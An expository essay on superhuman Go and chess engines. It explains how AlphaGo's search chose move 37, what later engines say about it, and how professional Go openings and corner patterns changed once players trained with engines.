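# Strategies that human experts learned from superhuman game-playing AI

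## How game programs passed human experts, and what it means to learn from them

A game-playing program is superhuman when it plays better than the best human players. In 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that specialists had expected even grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away.

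People kept playing both games, and professionals now train with engines, programs that play a board game and evaluate positions. Engines sometimes prefer moves that human experts had overlooked or rejected. It is easy to check that players now make some of these moves, but much harder to tell what they have learned by doing so.

### Go and chess in brief

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The main aim is to surround more empty territory than the opponent, according to the British Go Association's *How to Play*. Stones do not move once placed, but a player captures a stone, or a connected string of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. Black moves first, an advantage worth about seven points, so White normally receives that many points in compensation. A weaker player may begin with up to nine handicap stones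 on the board, and the number of stones measures the gap in strength between the two players. Over the centuries, players have worked out joseki, established sequences of good moves for both sides in a corner.

In chess, each side tries to checkmate the other, which means attacking the enemy king so that the opponent has no legal move. The game is a draw if neither side can possibly give checkmate, according to *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess*, the opening article of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation. Draws are very common between strong players.

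Chess and Go both have too many possible sequences of moves for a program to check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

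### How a program chooses a move

For decades, Plaat explains, chess programs had two main parts: a search function that looked ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function that scored each resulting position. The free engine Stockfish still worked this way in 2016. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish's evaluation as a weighted sum of features that experts had chosen by hand, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A grandmaster would have recognised nearly all of these features. Much of Stockfish's advantage over people came from examining about 70 million positions a second.

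Nobody found an equally good formula for Go, and Go programs stayed at amateur level. AlphaGo replaced the formula with two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, so the program can ignore most moves at each turn. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which lets the program stop looking ahead long before the end of the game.

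Both networks guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in many short passes. Each pass starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier passes reached through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier passes through it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P first, and a move's bonus shrinks as more passes go through it. When a pass reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and averages the result into Q for every move along the path. In AlphaGo, this evaluation is an even mix of the value network's estimate and the result of one fast simulated game. After the last pass, AlphaGo plays the move that the most passes went through. It can still choose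 a move with a low P if the first few passes through it return high evaluations.

### From human games to the rules alone

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then improved through self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself (here, against its own earlier versions), and won more than 80% of its games against the original. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on the outcomes of 30 million further self-play games. This version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

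In AlphaGo's tree search, the policy network trained to imitate people worked better than the copy that had become stronger through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo's search therefore started from the moves people were likely to play, even when it ended up choosing a different one.

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It started from random moves and the rules. A single network both assigned probabilities to moves and estimated the winner, replacing the separate policy and value networks. In each position the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually picked much stronger moves than the network alone would have. Training then moved the network's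 probabilities closer to those from the search and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The same team also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. This network predicted the moves of human professionals better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. The team thought AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a different kind of strategy from the one humans use.

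AlphaZero, introduced in December 2017, was a more general version that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each from the rules alone. It passed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so its advantage cannot have come from examining more positions.

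### Engines that players could use at home

DeepMind published its methods and many of its programs' games, but did not release the programs. Players could not use them to analyze their own positions, but outsiders soon rebuilt the programs.

| Date | Program | Game | What it learned from | Public could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Go | Human games, then self-play | No |
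| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | Self-play | No |
| October 2017 | Leela Zero | Go | Self-play | Yes |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Self-play | No |
| January 2018 | Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Self-play | Yes |
| February 2019 | KataGo | Go | Self-play, with some Go-specific aids | Yes |
| September 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Chess | Evaluations of millions of positions | Yes |

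The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Leela Chess Zero grew out of it. Tian (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, reported that another open-source version of AlphaZero, trained for two weeks on thousands of graphics processors, had won all 20 of its games against top Go professionals. KataGo needed far less computing power. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that it surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. According to KataGo's *Releases*, the program added support in July 2019 for Windows and for OpenCL, a standard that covers many makes of graphics card.

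In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its evaluation function and kept its older style of search, as the project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. The network learned from evaluations of millions of positions, whereas AlphaZero had started from the rules alone. Stockfish 12, the first release to include the network, ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. For version 14, the Stockfish team worked with the Leela Chess Zero project on training the network, and estimated that the result was at least 400 Elo points stronger than the Stockfish of early 2016. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. With a gap of 200 points, the stronger side is expected to score about 75%.

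### How an engine grades a human move

Strong engines on home computers let players and researchers measure the quality of human moves. The engine evaluates the position after its own best move and again after the move the person played, and the difference shows how much worse the person's move was.

Go engines measure how much a move loses by the change in the estimated probability of winning. If Black's best move would keep that probability at 52% and the move played lowers it to 47%, Black has lost five percentage points. Chess engines have traditionally counted in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player's average centipawn loss, which *Understanding Average Centipawn Loss In Chess* describes as the value a player drops, summarises their play in a game as one number.

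The name is now slightly misleading, because since version 15.1 a Stockfish evaluation of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whatever the material on the board. An evaluation of 0 means an almost certain draw.

A centipawn also matters more in some positions than in others. The chess site Lichess converts centipawns into a winning percentage with a formula that users quote in the forum thread *Show expected result, not only centi-pawns in analysis*:

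Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

A player who slips from +100 to 0 falls from 59.1% to 50%, a loss of about nine points. A player who slips from +800 to +700 has given up the same hundred centipawns but falls only from 95.0% to 92.9%. (This scale puts a level position at 50%, half a point for each side. It is closer to an expected score than to Stockfish's probability of an outright win.)

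These grades have limits that affect every measurement of human improvement. Lichess warns that Stockfish can evaluate whether a move is sound but not how hard it was to find, so scores tend to fall in complicated positions and rise in lopsided ones. Each grade also depends on an estimate that a stronger engine or a longer search might change. Finally, the grades cover only the moves, so someone who has memorised fifteen moves of engine analysis will score almost perfectly on them even without understanding why they are good.

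### Copying, applying and explaining

Suppose an engine gives up a pawn on the twelfth move of a well-known chess opening, where people had always defended it. A player who memorises the sacrifice and repeats it in the same position is copying. This can win games, but it doesn't help if the opponent chooses a different eleventh move.

A player is applying the idea if they give up a pawn in another opening, with the pieces on other squares, and the engine also rates that choice highly. Evidence of this has to come from positions the player has not studied, since success in familiar ones could be memory.

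Explaining a move means knowing the program's reason for it. Perhaps the sacrifice works because the opponent must use a turn to take the pawn while their king is still two moves from safety. Someone who knows the right reason can predict when the engine will stop recommending the sacrifice, for instance once the king is safe. A plausible story told after the game is much weaker evidence of understanding, because strong players can produce one for almost any good move.

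It is not obvious what a program's reason for a move would be. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) observe that the mathematical reason is always that the chosen line has the highest estimated value at each step. Many conceptual explanations may fit a single choice. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed to another person or program and that helps with a task. For example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can pick out beaks on birds. They later used this definition to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters. By the terms above, it tests whether a player can apply an idea, so a player can pass and still be unable to give the reason, as people often are with their own skills.

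### What machines know and people do not

Schut and colleagues picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M, where knowledge includes the abilities it supports. The overlap is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only machines know. Their leading example of M−H is move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol and which surprised both him and the commentators.

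In Go and chess, much of what the programs learned overlaps with what human experts already knew. AlphaGo Zero discovered common human joseki during training without having seen a human game, and later played previously unknown variations more often. AlphaZero independently found each of the twelve most popular human chess openings. That experts can recognise so much of what self-play produced gives some reason to hope that they can learn the unfamiliar part too.

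People may not be able to learn everything that makes a program stronger than they are. A program may have knowledge that people lack, combine familiar knowledge in new ways, or simply calculate more. Schut and colleagues set the last possibility aside because extra calculation isn't something people could learn from a program. With its tree search, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, choosing the most probable move without looking ahead, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. So a great deal of the program's skill comes from the network's immediate judgement of a position, the part that most resembles a professional's intuition. But the remaining 2,000 points or so depend on a search that no person could carry out at the board, and a strategy that works only with such a search might be useless or even harmful to a human player.

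Whether humans could learn strategies that programs found without human teaching is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for copying a strategy, applying it and explaining it. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the clearest cases because they trained without human games. The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol is a mixed case because its policy network was first trained to imitate human moves.

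## AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played move 37 on 10 March 2016, in the second of its five games against Lee Sedol. People often cite it as the moment a machine had an original idea. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis still presents it that way in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), where he writes that this "single creative play" demonstrated the potential of AI. It is less clear what the move taught anyone about Go.

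### The move and the first reactions

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. Michael Redmond, an English-language commentator and a professional of the highest rank, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that nothing in game 1 had seemed original and that AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui had been too orthodox. In game 2 it played fast, unconventional moves from the start. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, picked out two of them. At move 13 AlphaGo built a position at the top of the board, whereas professionals would first have extended at the bottom. Move 15 was a peep, a threat to cut the opponent's stones apart, which players usually save for much later.

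By move 37, Lee had a stone on the right side, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above it, on the fifth line, a move Go players call a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the opponent towards the edge and builds strength facing the centre, but it lets the opponent extend along the line underneath and take the territory between that line and the edge. The higher the line, the more territory the opponent can take. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalled that players learn very young to make this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes his account in a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour.

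Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a Go player who watched the broadcast says Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board, then moved it because its placement seemed obviously wrong. According to this viewer, the commentators first suspected a placement error, then said they did not understand the move, then called it bad, and finally came to accept it.

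The DeepMind staff who had helped build AlphaGo also had to guess why it had played the move. Marc Lanctot, a member of the AlphaGo team, was watching in the London office while a colleague, Lucas Baker, explained the games to the room. In an account written for Dharna and colleagues, Lanctot recalls that Baker paused, taken aback, then tried to work out the reason for the move and said it was not something to expect in a human game. The room spent the next hour or two discussing what the move might be for.

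*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to move 37; other accounts put it at about 15. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but he said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

### What the stone did later in the game

Kierulf thought that AlphaGo's earlier play made sense after move 37. The peep at move 15 had looked premature, but it worked together with a further stone at move 29 and the shoulder hit at move 37, and Black ended up with about ten points of territory in that area. Silver said that the stone at move 37 formed a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

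The reports from that week give this some support. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) says that Lee was outclassed during the middle game in the centre, where a fifth-line stone should help. Black was only a few points ahead when Lee resigned. But we can't work out from the ten points how much move 37 gained, since Black would have got something from a different move too. Redmond also thought the game was balanced until the middle game, and that AlphaGo then built up its lead after Lee played a few slack moves, while Lee never felt ahead.

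### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from

After the game, DeepMind reported that the move had odds of about 1 in 10,000. The first reports could easily be misread as giving the chance that AlphaGo would play it. Redmond, for example, said that a programmer had looked up "the possibility of playing that move" in AlphaGo's files and found it was about 1 in 10,000.

Dean, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning at Cornell, explains that the number came from the policy network DeepMind had trained to imitate people. The number estimates the chance that a strong human player would choose the move.

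"Strong" here means ranked 6 to 9 dan on an internet server, at least for the version of the network that Silver and colleagues described in January 2016. That version had learned from 160,000 games between such players, more than a third of them handicap games. These players were highly skilled, but they were a different population from Lee's professional rivals playing with two hours each on the clock. The estimate is also hard to check because the exact position had almost certainly never occurred before, so the network was generalising from similar positions.

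A low probability that a human would play a move doesn't show whether the move is good. Black had more than 300 empty points at move 37, and most would have served no purpose, so a good predictor of human play should give many of them a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. AlphaGo's search explains why it chose move 37.

### How an unlikely move can win the search

Each pass of AlphaGo's tree search follows the move with the highest Q + u, its average evaluation plus a bonus. Q runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a Q of 0 means even chances. With the setting that Silver and colleagues used against Fan Hui, the full formula for the bonus is:

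u = 5 × P × √(total passes through the position) / (1 + passes through this move)

P is the probability from the policy network, also called the prior. The square root matters most for an unlikely move. Until the search tries the move, the bottom of the fraction stays at 1 while the top keeps growing, so the move's bonus rises slowly. If a favourite receives all the passes, its bonus shrinks.

In an invented position with two serious candidates, move A is the obvious choice. It has a prior of 0.5, and every pass through it returns 0, an even game. Move B has a prior of 0.0001, but every pass through it would return 0.1, a 55% chance of winning. An untried move starts with a Q of 0.

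| Total passes | Passes through A | Q + u for A | Passes through B | Q + u for B | Next pass follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.0050 | A |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0250 | A |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0353 | 0 | 0.0354 | B |
| 5,001 | 5,000 | 0.0354 | 1 | 0.1177 | B |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.0500 | 5,001 | 0.1000 | B |

For 5,000 passes the search does not look at B once. Then B's bonus edges past A's, and a single pass goes through it. The result is better than anything A has offered, so the next pass follows B as well, and the one after that. By pass 10,001 B has received more passes than A, so AlphaGo would play B if the search stopped here. (The match version searched for longer when the most-visited move and the move with the highest Q were different.)

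Ten thousand search passes was not many for AlphaGo, whose larger version ran on 1,202 processors. A single processor thread could play about a thousand fast simulated games a second from an empty board.

The real search was less orderly than this. AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them, which changes how soon the search first tries an unlikely move. The evaluations were also noisy, because half of each one was the win or loss of a single simulated game. If the first simulated game after B had ended in a loss, that pass would have returned −0.45 instead of 0.1. By the formula alone, the search would not have tried B again until it had made more than three million passes. Bailey (2017) asked in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* how much the move depended on chance, and the arithmetic suggests that chance could matter a good deal when a prior is this low.

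Redmond aptly described the move as "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" until the analysis of the variations promoted it to first choice. So the part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games counted against move 37, but the search chose it because it led to positions that AlphaGo evaluated highly. The fast policy that played the simulated games had also learned from human moves, whereas the value network had learned from self-play, so if any one component deserves the credit for the novelty, it is probably the value network.

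### What later engines say about it

Engines much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 have since rated move 37 as good but not exceptional. In December 2019, the Go analysis site AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo. According to its *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

In the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer reports that modern engines' evaluations of the position change little over move 37 and the two or three moves around it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good, so move 37 did not decide the game. That is hard to reconcile with Silver's recollection that the stone won the game. I would trust the engines over a spectator's account here, because they compare the move with its alternatives instead of judging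 it only by what happened next.

KataGo's network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, whereas AlphaGo needed a search to find it in 2016. The 25% isn't directly comparable with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, because AlphaGo's policy network predicted what people would play, while KataGo's learned from self-play which moves its own search tends to choose. Still, the gap of more than a thousandfold shows how ordinary the idea has become for an engine.

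The developer also doubts that deep calculation had much to do with the move. No critical tactics depend on it, and the shapes that can follow are easy to see. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves, and the developer thinks no player or engine could settle that by calculation alone. On this view, AlphaGo's search only looked far enough past an unpopular move for the value network to evaluate the result.

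### Lee's move 78

Lee lost game 3, then won game 4 with move 78, which wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo had rated the move as improbable, and Google DeepMind gives its odds as 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. According to Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move.

The selection rule suggests why such a reply is dangerous. Move 37 was an option for AlphaGo at the first step of every pass, where passes add up fastest. Move 78, the wedge, was Lee's move, so it lay deeper in the tree while AlphaGo was choosing its earlier moves, and its bonus could rise only on passes that reached the position just before it. With the numbers in the example above, 5,000 passes would have to reach that position before one of them tried the wedge. AlphaGo may well have hardly examined it until Lee played it.

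The wedge's low prior cannot be the whole explanation, because it stopped mattering once the stone was on the board and every pass started from the position with the wedge in it. AlphaGo still went wrong after that, either because it evaluated the resulting positions poorly or because it needed to search further. KataGo's developer says that even modern engines are weakest in deep, sharp tactics, where one exact sequence decides the outcome, and strongest in positions with many reasonable moves and no such sequence. The wedge started a fight, whereas move 37 was a choice among many reasonable moves.

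DeepMind's team first suspected a fault in the program. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so the team could look for bugs, but they found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou attributed the apparent fault to Lee's ingenious move.

The policy network's estimate of 1 in 10,000 means that strong players on a Go server would rarely have chosen either move. Lee found one of the two and AlphaGo found the other, so a person can still find a move with a very low estimate.

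### What players took from move 37

The 36 moves that came before move 37 are very unlikely to be repeated, but players could still copy its shape, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Silver, who led the project, said in an interview four years after the match that people now consider this reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. A count of fifth-line shoulder hits in professional games before and after 2016 would be better evidence than his recollection. Even a sharp rise would show only that players had picked up the shape, unless engine analysis also supported where they were using it.

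KataGo's developer thinks other surprises from engines have affected professional play much more than move 37 did. The larger changes came in the openings, where players could learn from AlphaGo's later games and then from public engines.

The person who started the LessWrong discussion had never played Go and offered $50, perhaps as much as $100, for a thorough explanation of the move. Ideally, the explanation would let a reader look at a series of similar boards, decide which of them called for a move like 37, find the right point and say why. Passing this demanding test would come close to showing that the reader could both apply the idea and explain it. The developer replied that the move is probably impossible to explain in words in any practical way, because it depends on an overall feeling for which positions are preferable. If so, professionals who now see such moves differently would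 have learned to do so mostly by practising with engines and against opponents who had trained with them, and much less through reasons they could state.

This may be too pessimistic. Kierulf's account, that move 37 worked together with the stones at 15 and 29, is at least a partial reason, and it can be tested. If it is right, the shoulder hit should look worse without those two stones, which anyone with KataGo could check by removing them from the board. If the evaluation of the move barely changed compared with its alternatives, the account would be one of the plausible stories that strong players can tell about almost any good move.

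In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries by Fan Hui and two top Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, on all five games. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), these included AlphaGo's own assessments during play. Readers could see how highly AlphaGo rated a position but not why, and they could not have it evaluate a changed position for comparison. They could learn from move 37 that the rule against fifth-line shoulder hits has exceptions, but they needed an engine of their own to find out where those exceptions were.

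## How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's later games changed how professionals play in the corners of the board. Go players usually begin there because two edges already help to enclose territory, and they had hundreds of joseki, or standard sequences of corner moves. Within a few years of Lee Sedol's defeat, professionals had abandoned many of the most popular joseki.

### The early 3-3 invasion

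Many games begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, which lies on the fourth line from both edges. Such a stone faces the rest of the board and leaves the corner open. The opponent can invade by playing on the 3-3 point, one step diagonally toward the corner. In the textbook sequence, the invader gets a small, safe group in the corner, and the owner of the 4-4 stone gets a wall of stones facing outwards. Go players call a wall's effect on the surrounding area "influence".

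Teachers advised against invading early, a view AlphaGo departed from. According to Lucas Baker of DeepMind and Fan Hui in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017), players had long thought the textbook sequence unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence. Professionals did use it later in the game, when nearby stones had already reduced the influence of the opponent's wall.

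AlphaGo invaded the corner early and left out the last four moves of the textbook sequence. In those moves, the invader pushes under the opponent's wall along the second line, the opponent blocks, the invader connects, and the opponent repairs a weak point. This secures the corner but also strengthens the wall. Without these moves, AlphaGo's group was slightly less secure, but AlphaGo could still escape along the side or play the missing moves later. If the opponent stopped one plan, it could switch to the other. It had also taken territory while giving the opponent only moderate influence.

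In January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo called Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. By that April, according to Baker and Fan, at least one professional had tried the shortened 3-3 invasion in an official game. It is harder to tell how fast the invasion spread after that. MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI*, a summary of research on 69,974 professional games, reports that players significantly changed their first invading move in each corner once strong engines were available. That is consistent with the 3-3 invasion spreading rapidly, but the summary gives no separate figures for it.

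Players can explain why this invasion works, whereas KataGo's developer doubted that anyone could usefully explain move 37. The corner territory is certain, and a wall with a weakness in it is worth less than people had assumed. This explanation also implies that the invasion should be a mistake when the wall would work well with stones the opponent already has nearby. But people worked out the explanation after seeing the move, and a player can repeat the sequence without knowing the explanation.

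### The Magic Sword and the value of a wall

AlphaGo also found a new way to play the Magic Sword, a famously complicated family of joseki. Normally one player ends up with the corner and the other with the side. Baker and Fan show that AlphaGo often let the opponent shut it in, in exchange for more territory. Most players would have refused this trade because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. AlphaGo then approached the wall, which could come under attack if the opponent did not reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, soon played the same line in a tournament game and won.

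In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line. According to a Go saying, the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. The six stones surrounded just four points, but they kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both sides until it had a winning position.

Baker and Fan think the value of influence depends entirely on the context, so these examples don't mean that walls are worth little. Their first example is a game in which AlphaGo left White three corners while it built influence across the whole board. A player can copy the Magic Sword variation from a diagram, but applying the idea means judging what a wall is worth in a position that nobody has analysed.

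### Which joseki AlphaGo Zero kept

Unlike Master, AlphaGo Zero did not start its training from human games, so its choices are a better test of which joseki depend only on the rules of Go. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues tracked how often corner sequences appeared in its self-play games. It rediscovered common joseki, including the small avalanche and the attach-and-draw-back.

AlphaGo Zero's preferences kept changing during training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was a 3-3 invasion in a form that professionals already used, and it later replaced this form with a new variation. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both came to favour the 3-3 invasion from very different starting points, so the move is unlikely to be a quirk of one program's training.

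*AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, a Go player's review of the published games on 361points, describes missing the early 3-3 invasion as the biggest blind spot in human Go. Its candidate for the second biggest concerns the traditional reply when an opponent has approached a 4-4 stone from both sides. The oldest record it gives of that reply is from 1881, and professionals in China, Korea and Japan were still using it, but AlphaGo Zero never played it in the published games. Its absence from so few games does not show that it is a bad move, and the review notes that AlphaGo Zero might avoid a shape that is only slightly worse than the alternative.

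Master and AlphaGo Zero also tended to reply differently here. Master usually connected its stones solidly, while AlphaGo Zero tended to place a stone directly against one of the attacking stones, which left the corner weaker and the outside stronger. AlphaGo chose its moves by evaluating the whole board and had no separate knowledge of joseki (standard corner sequences), so someone who memorises one of its corner sequences learns the moves but not when to play them.

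### Studying with an engine

A player can enter any position into an engine on a home computer. The engine lists candidate moves, each with an estimated probability of winning and a predicted continuation. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points. The player can then try another move, or shift a stone and run the analysis again.

Professionals now spend hours a day practising with engines. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, spends more than ten, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Players used to rest or look through game records on the day before a match. Now they practise with engines until just before it starts, according to 장's *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (2026), a report on a public conversation with Lee Sedol. Many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions, according to Fanatical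 Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026).

News reports often measure this influence by how many of a player's moves match the engine's choice. 羊城晚报 gives 37.5% for Shin against an average of 28.5%. Such figures are poor evidence of copying, because two strong players will often choose the same move independently. AlphaGo Zero's network, after three days of training, gave its highest probability to the move that a human professional had actually played in 49% of positions, and those professionals could not have copied a program that DeepMind had not yet announced. (The percentages are not comparable with Shin's, since the engines and the counting methods may differ.)

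*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared the moves in 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves had long been getting closer to the program's choices, but agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The timing suggests that people were learning from engines.

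Players complain that the engine doesn't explain its moves. A feature by the journalist Michelle Kim, shared on a chess forum (smatovic, 2026, in *Article*), reports that even top players do not understand all of them. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female professionals, says the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, compares it to an answer key. He told an audience in September 2026 that a player who understood about three of every ten engine moves could reach the top ranks. His estimate is rough, but it implies that the best players use many moves they cannot explain.

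A Go teacher argues in *how go players disempower themselves to ai* that people who review their games with an engine tend to agree with its suggestions and realise how little they have understood only when they no longer have it. The teacher's evidence comes mostly from amateur students, and one commenter objects that players have always copied strong masters without understanding them. In 1996, for example, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in an opening. The move soon disappeared from professional play despite its popularity and respectable record, although players could ask Go Seigen to explain his criticism, which they can't do with an engine.

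### Fewer corner patterns

Three studies measured different aspects of how professional play changed, so their findings appear to disagree. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a sharp loss of variety. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a brief and modest disturbance. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting change in style that began before AlphaGo.

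| Study | Years | Professional games | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 2003–2021 | 69,996 | The first eight moves in a corner |
| Beheim | 1600–2024 | 118,348 | The first two moves of the game |
| Cerioli and colleagues | 1980–2026 | About 150 per four-year period | How strongly areas of the board depend on one another |

Choi and colleagues define a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner, and they look only at the first corner where the players fight. The four most common patterns together made up 8–13% of the total before 2017, and that share then rose to 37%. The most popular new pattern rose from almost 0% to 18.7%.

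They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, which gives the probability that two patterns picked at random are the same. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Most players had discovered the same new patterns. In 2017, Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, had said that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that everyone was trying new styles.

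The strongest professionals converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of players, against 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because engines do not explain their moves, players have to work out the meaning themselves, and top players are better at this. But the same gap would also appear if top players memorised more, or if they had more to lose by leaving lines they had already checked. Players also spent less time on these patterns than before and more on the later, less predictable part of the game. Preparation at home would explain this shift, whether or not players understood what they had prepared.

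The study divides its data at February 2017, when the public could first download Leela, a predecessor of Leela Zero. Master had played its 60 games only a month earlier. According to the Go teacher's essay, Leela 0.11, the version in wide use a year later, was only about as strong as the best European players. Professionals may therefore have taken the first new patterns from Master's games and used home engines to explore them later. Yearly figures are too coarse to separate the influence of Master's games from that of home engines.

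### Why the first two moves changed little

Beheim used a much longer record, from 1600 to 2024, and removed every game in which a program played. For each year the study compares how often players chose each pair of opening moves, one by Black and one by White, with the year before. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two years' sets of frequencies and M is their average, then:

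divergence = ½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M), where D(P, M) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if players switched entirely to openings that nobody had used the year before. If there were only two openings and their shares moved from 50–50 to 70–30, it would be about 0.03.

The divergence jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Beheim considers this change modest by historical standards. In the early 1930s, young professionals including Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru introduced many radically new openings, most of which had vanished by the 1990s. No new family of openings appeared after AlphaGo. Beheim thinks this is because people and engines had already largely converged, since programs that trained without human games settled on many of the same opening moves as people.

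This measure misses most of the changes in the corners. Suppose both players began on 4-4 points in every game of 2015 and 2018. If nobody invaded at a 3-3 point in the first ten moves in 2015, but a player did so on move 6 of every game in 2018, the divergence for the first two moves would still be zero. Beheim also found a similar short spike for moves 3 to 5, but those moves come before this invasion and the corner sequence that follows it.

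Beheim also mapped a sample of openings by how many of their first 50 moves differed. No new cluster appeared after AlphaGo. But the first three moves largely determine a game's cluster, and a new eight-move corner pattern changes at most eight of the 50 moves, so players could replace most of their joseki without creating a new cluster.

The two studies also found different trends in diversity. The variety of first moves had reached a low in 2012 and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived, while the variety of corner patterns collapsed. These findings can both be true if players start from a few more combinations of points and then follow fewer sequences from them. Beheim's data are consistent with this explanation. When both players start on neighbouring 4-4 points, the number of common continuations over the first seven moves grew during the internet era and shrank again after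 AlphaGo.

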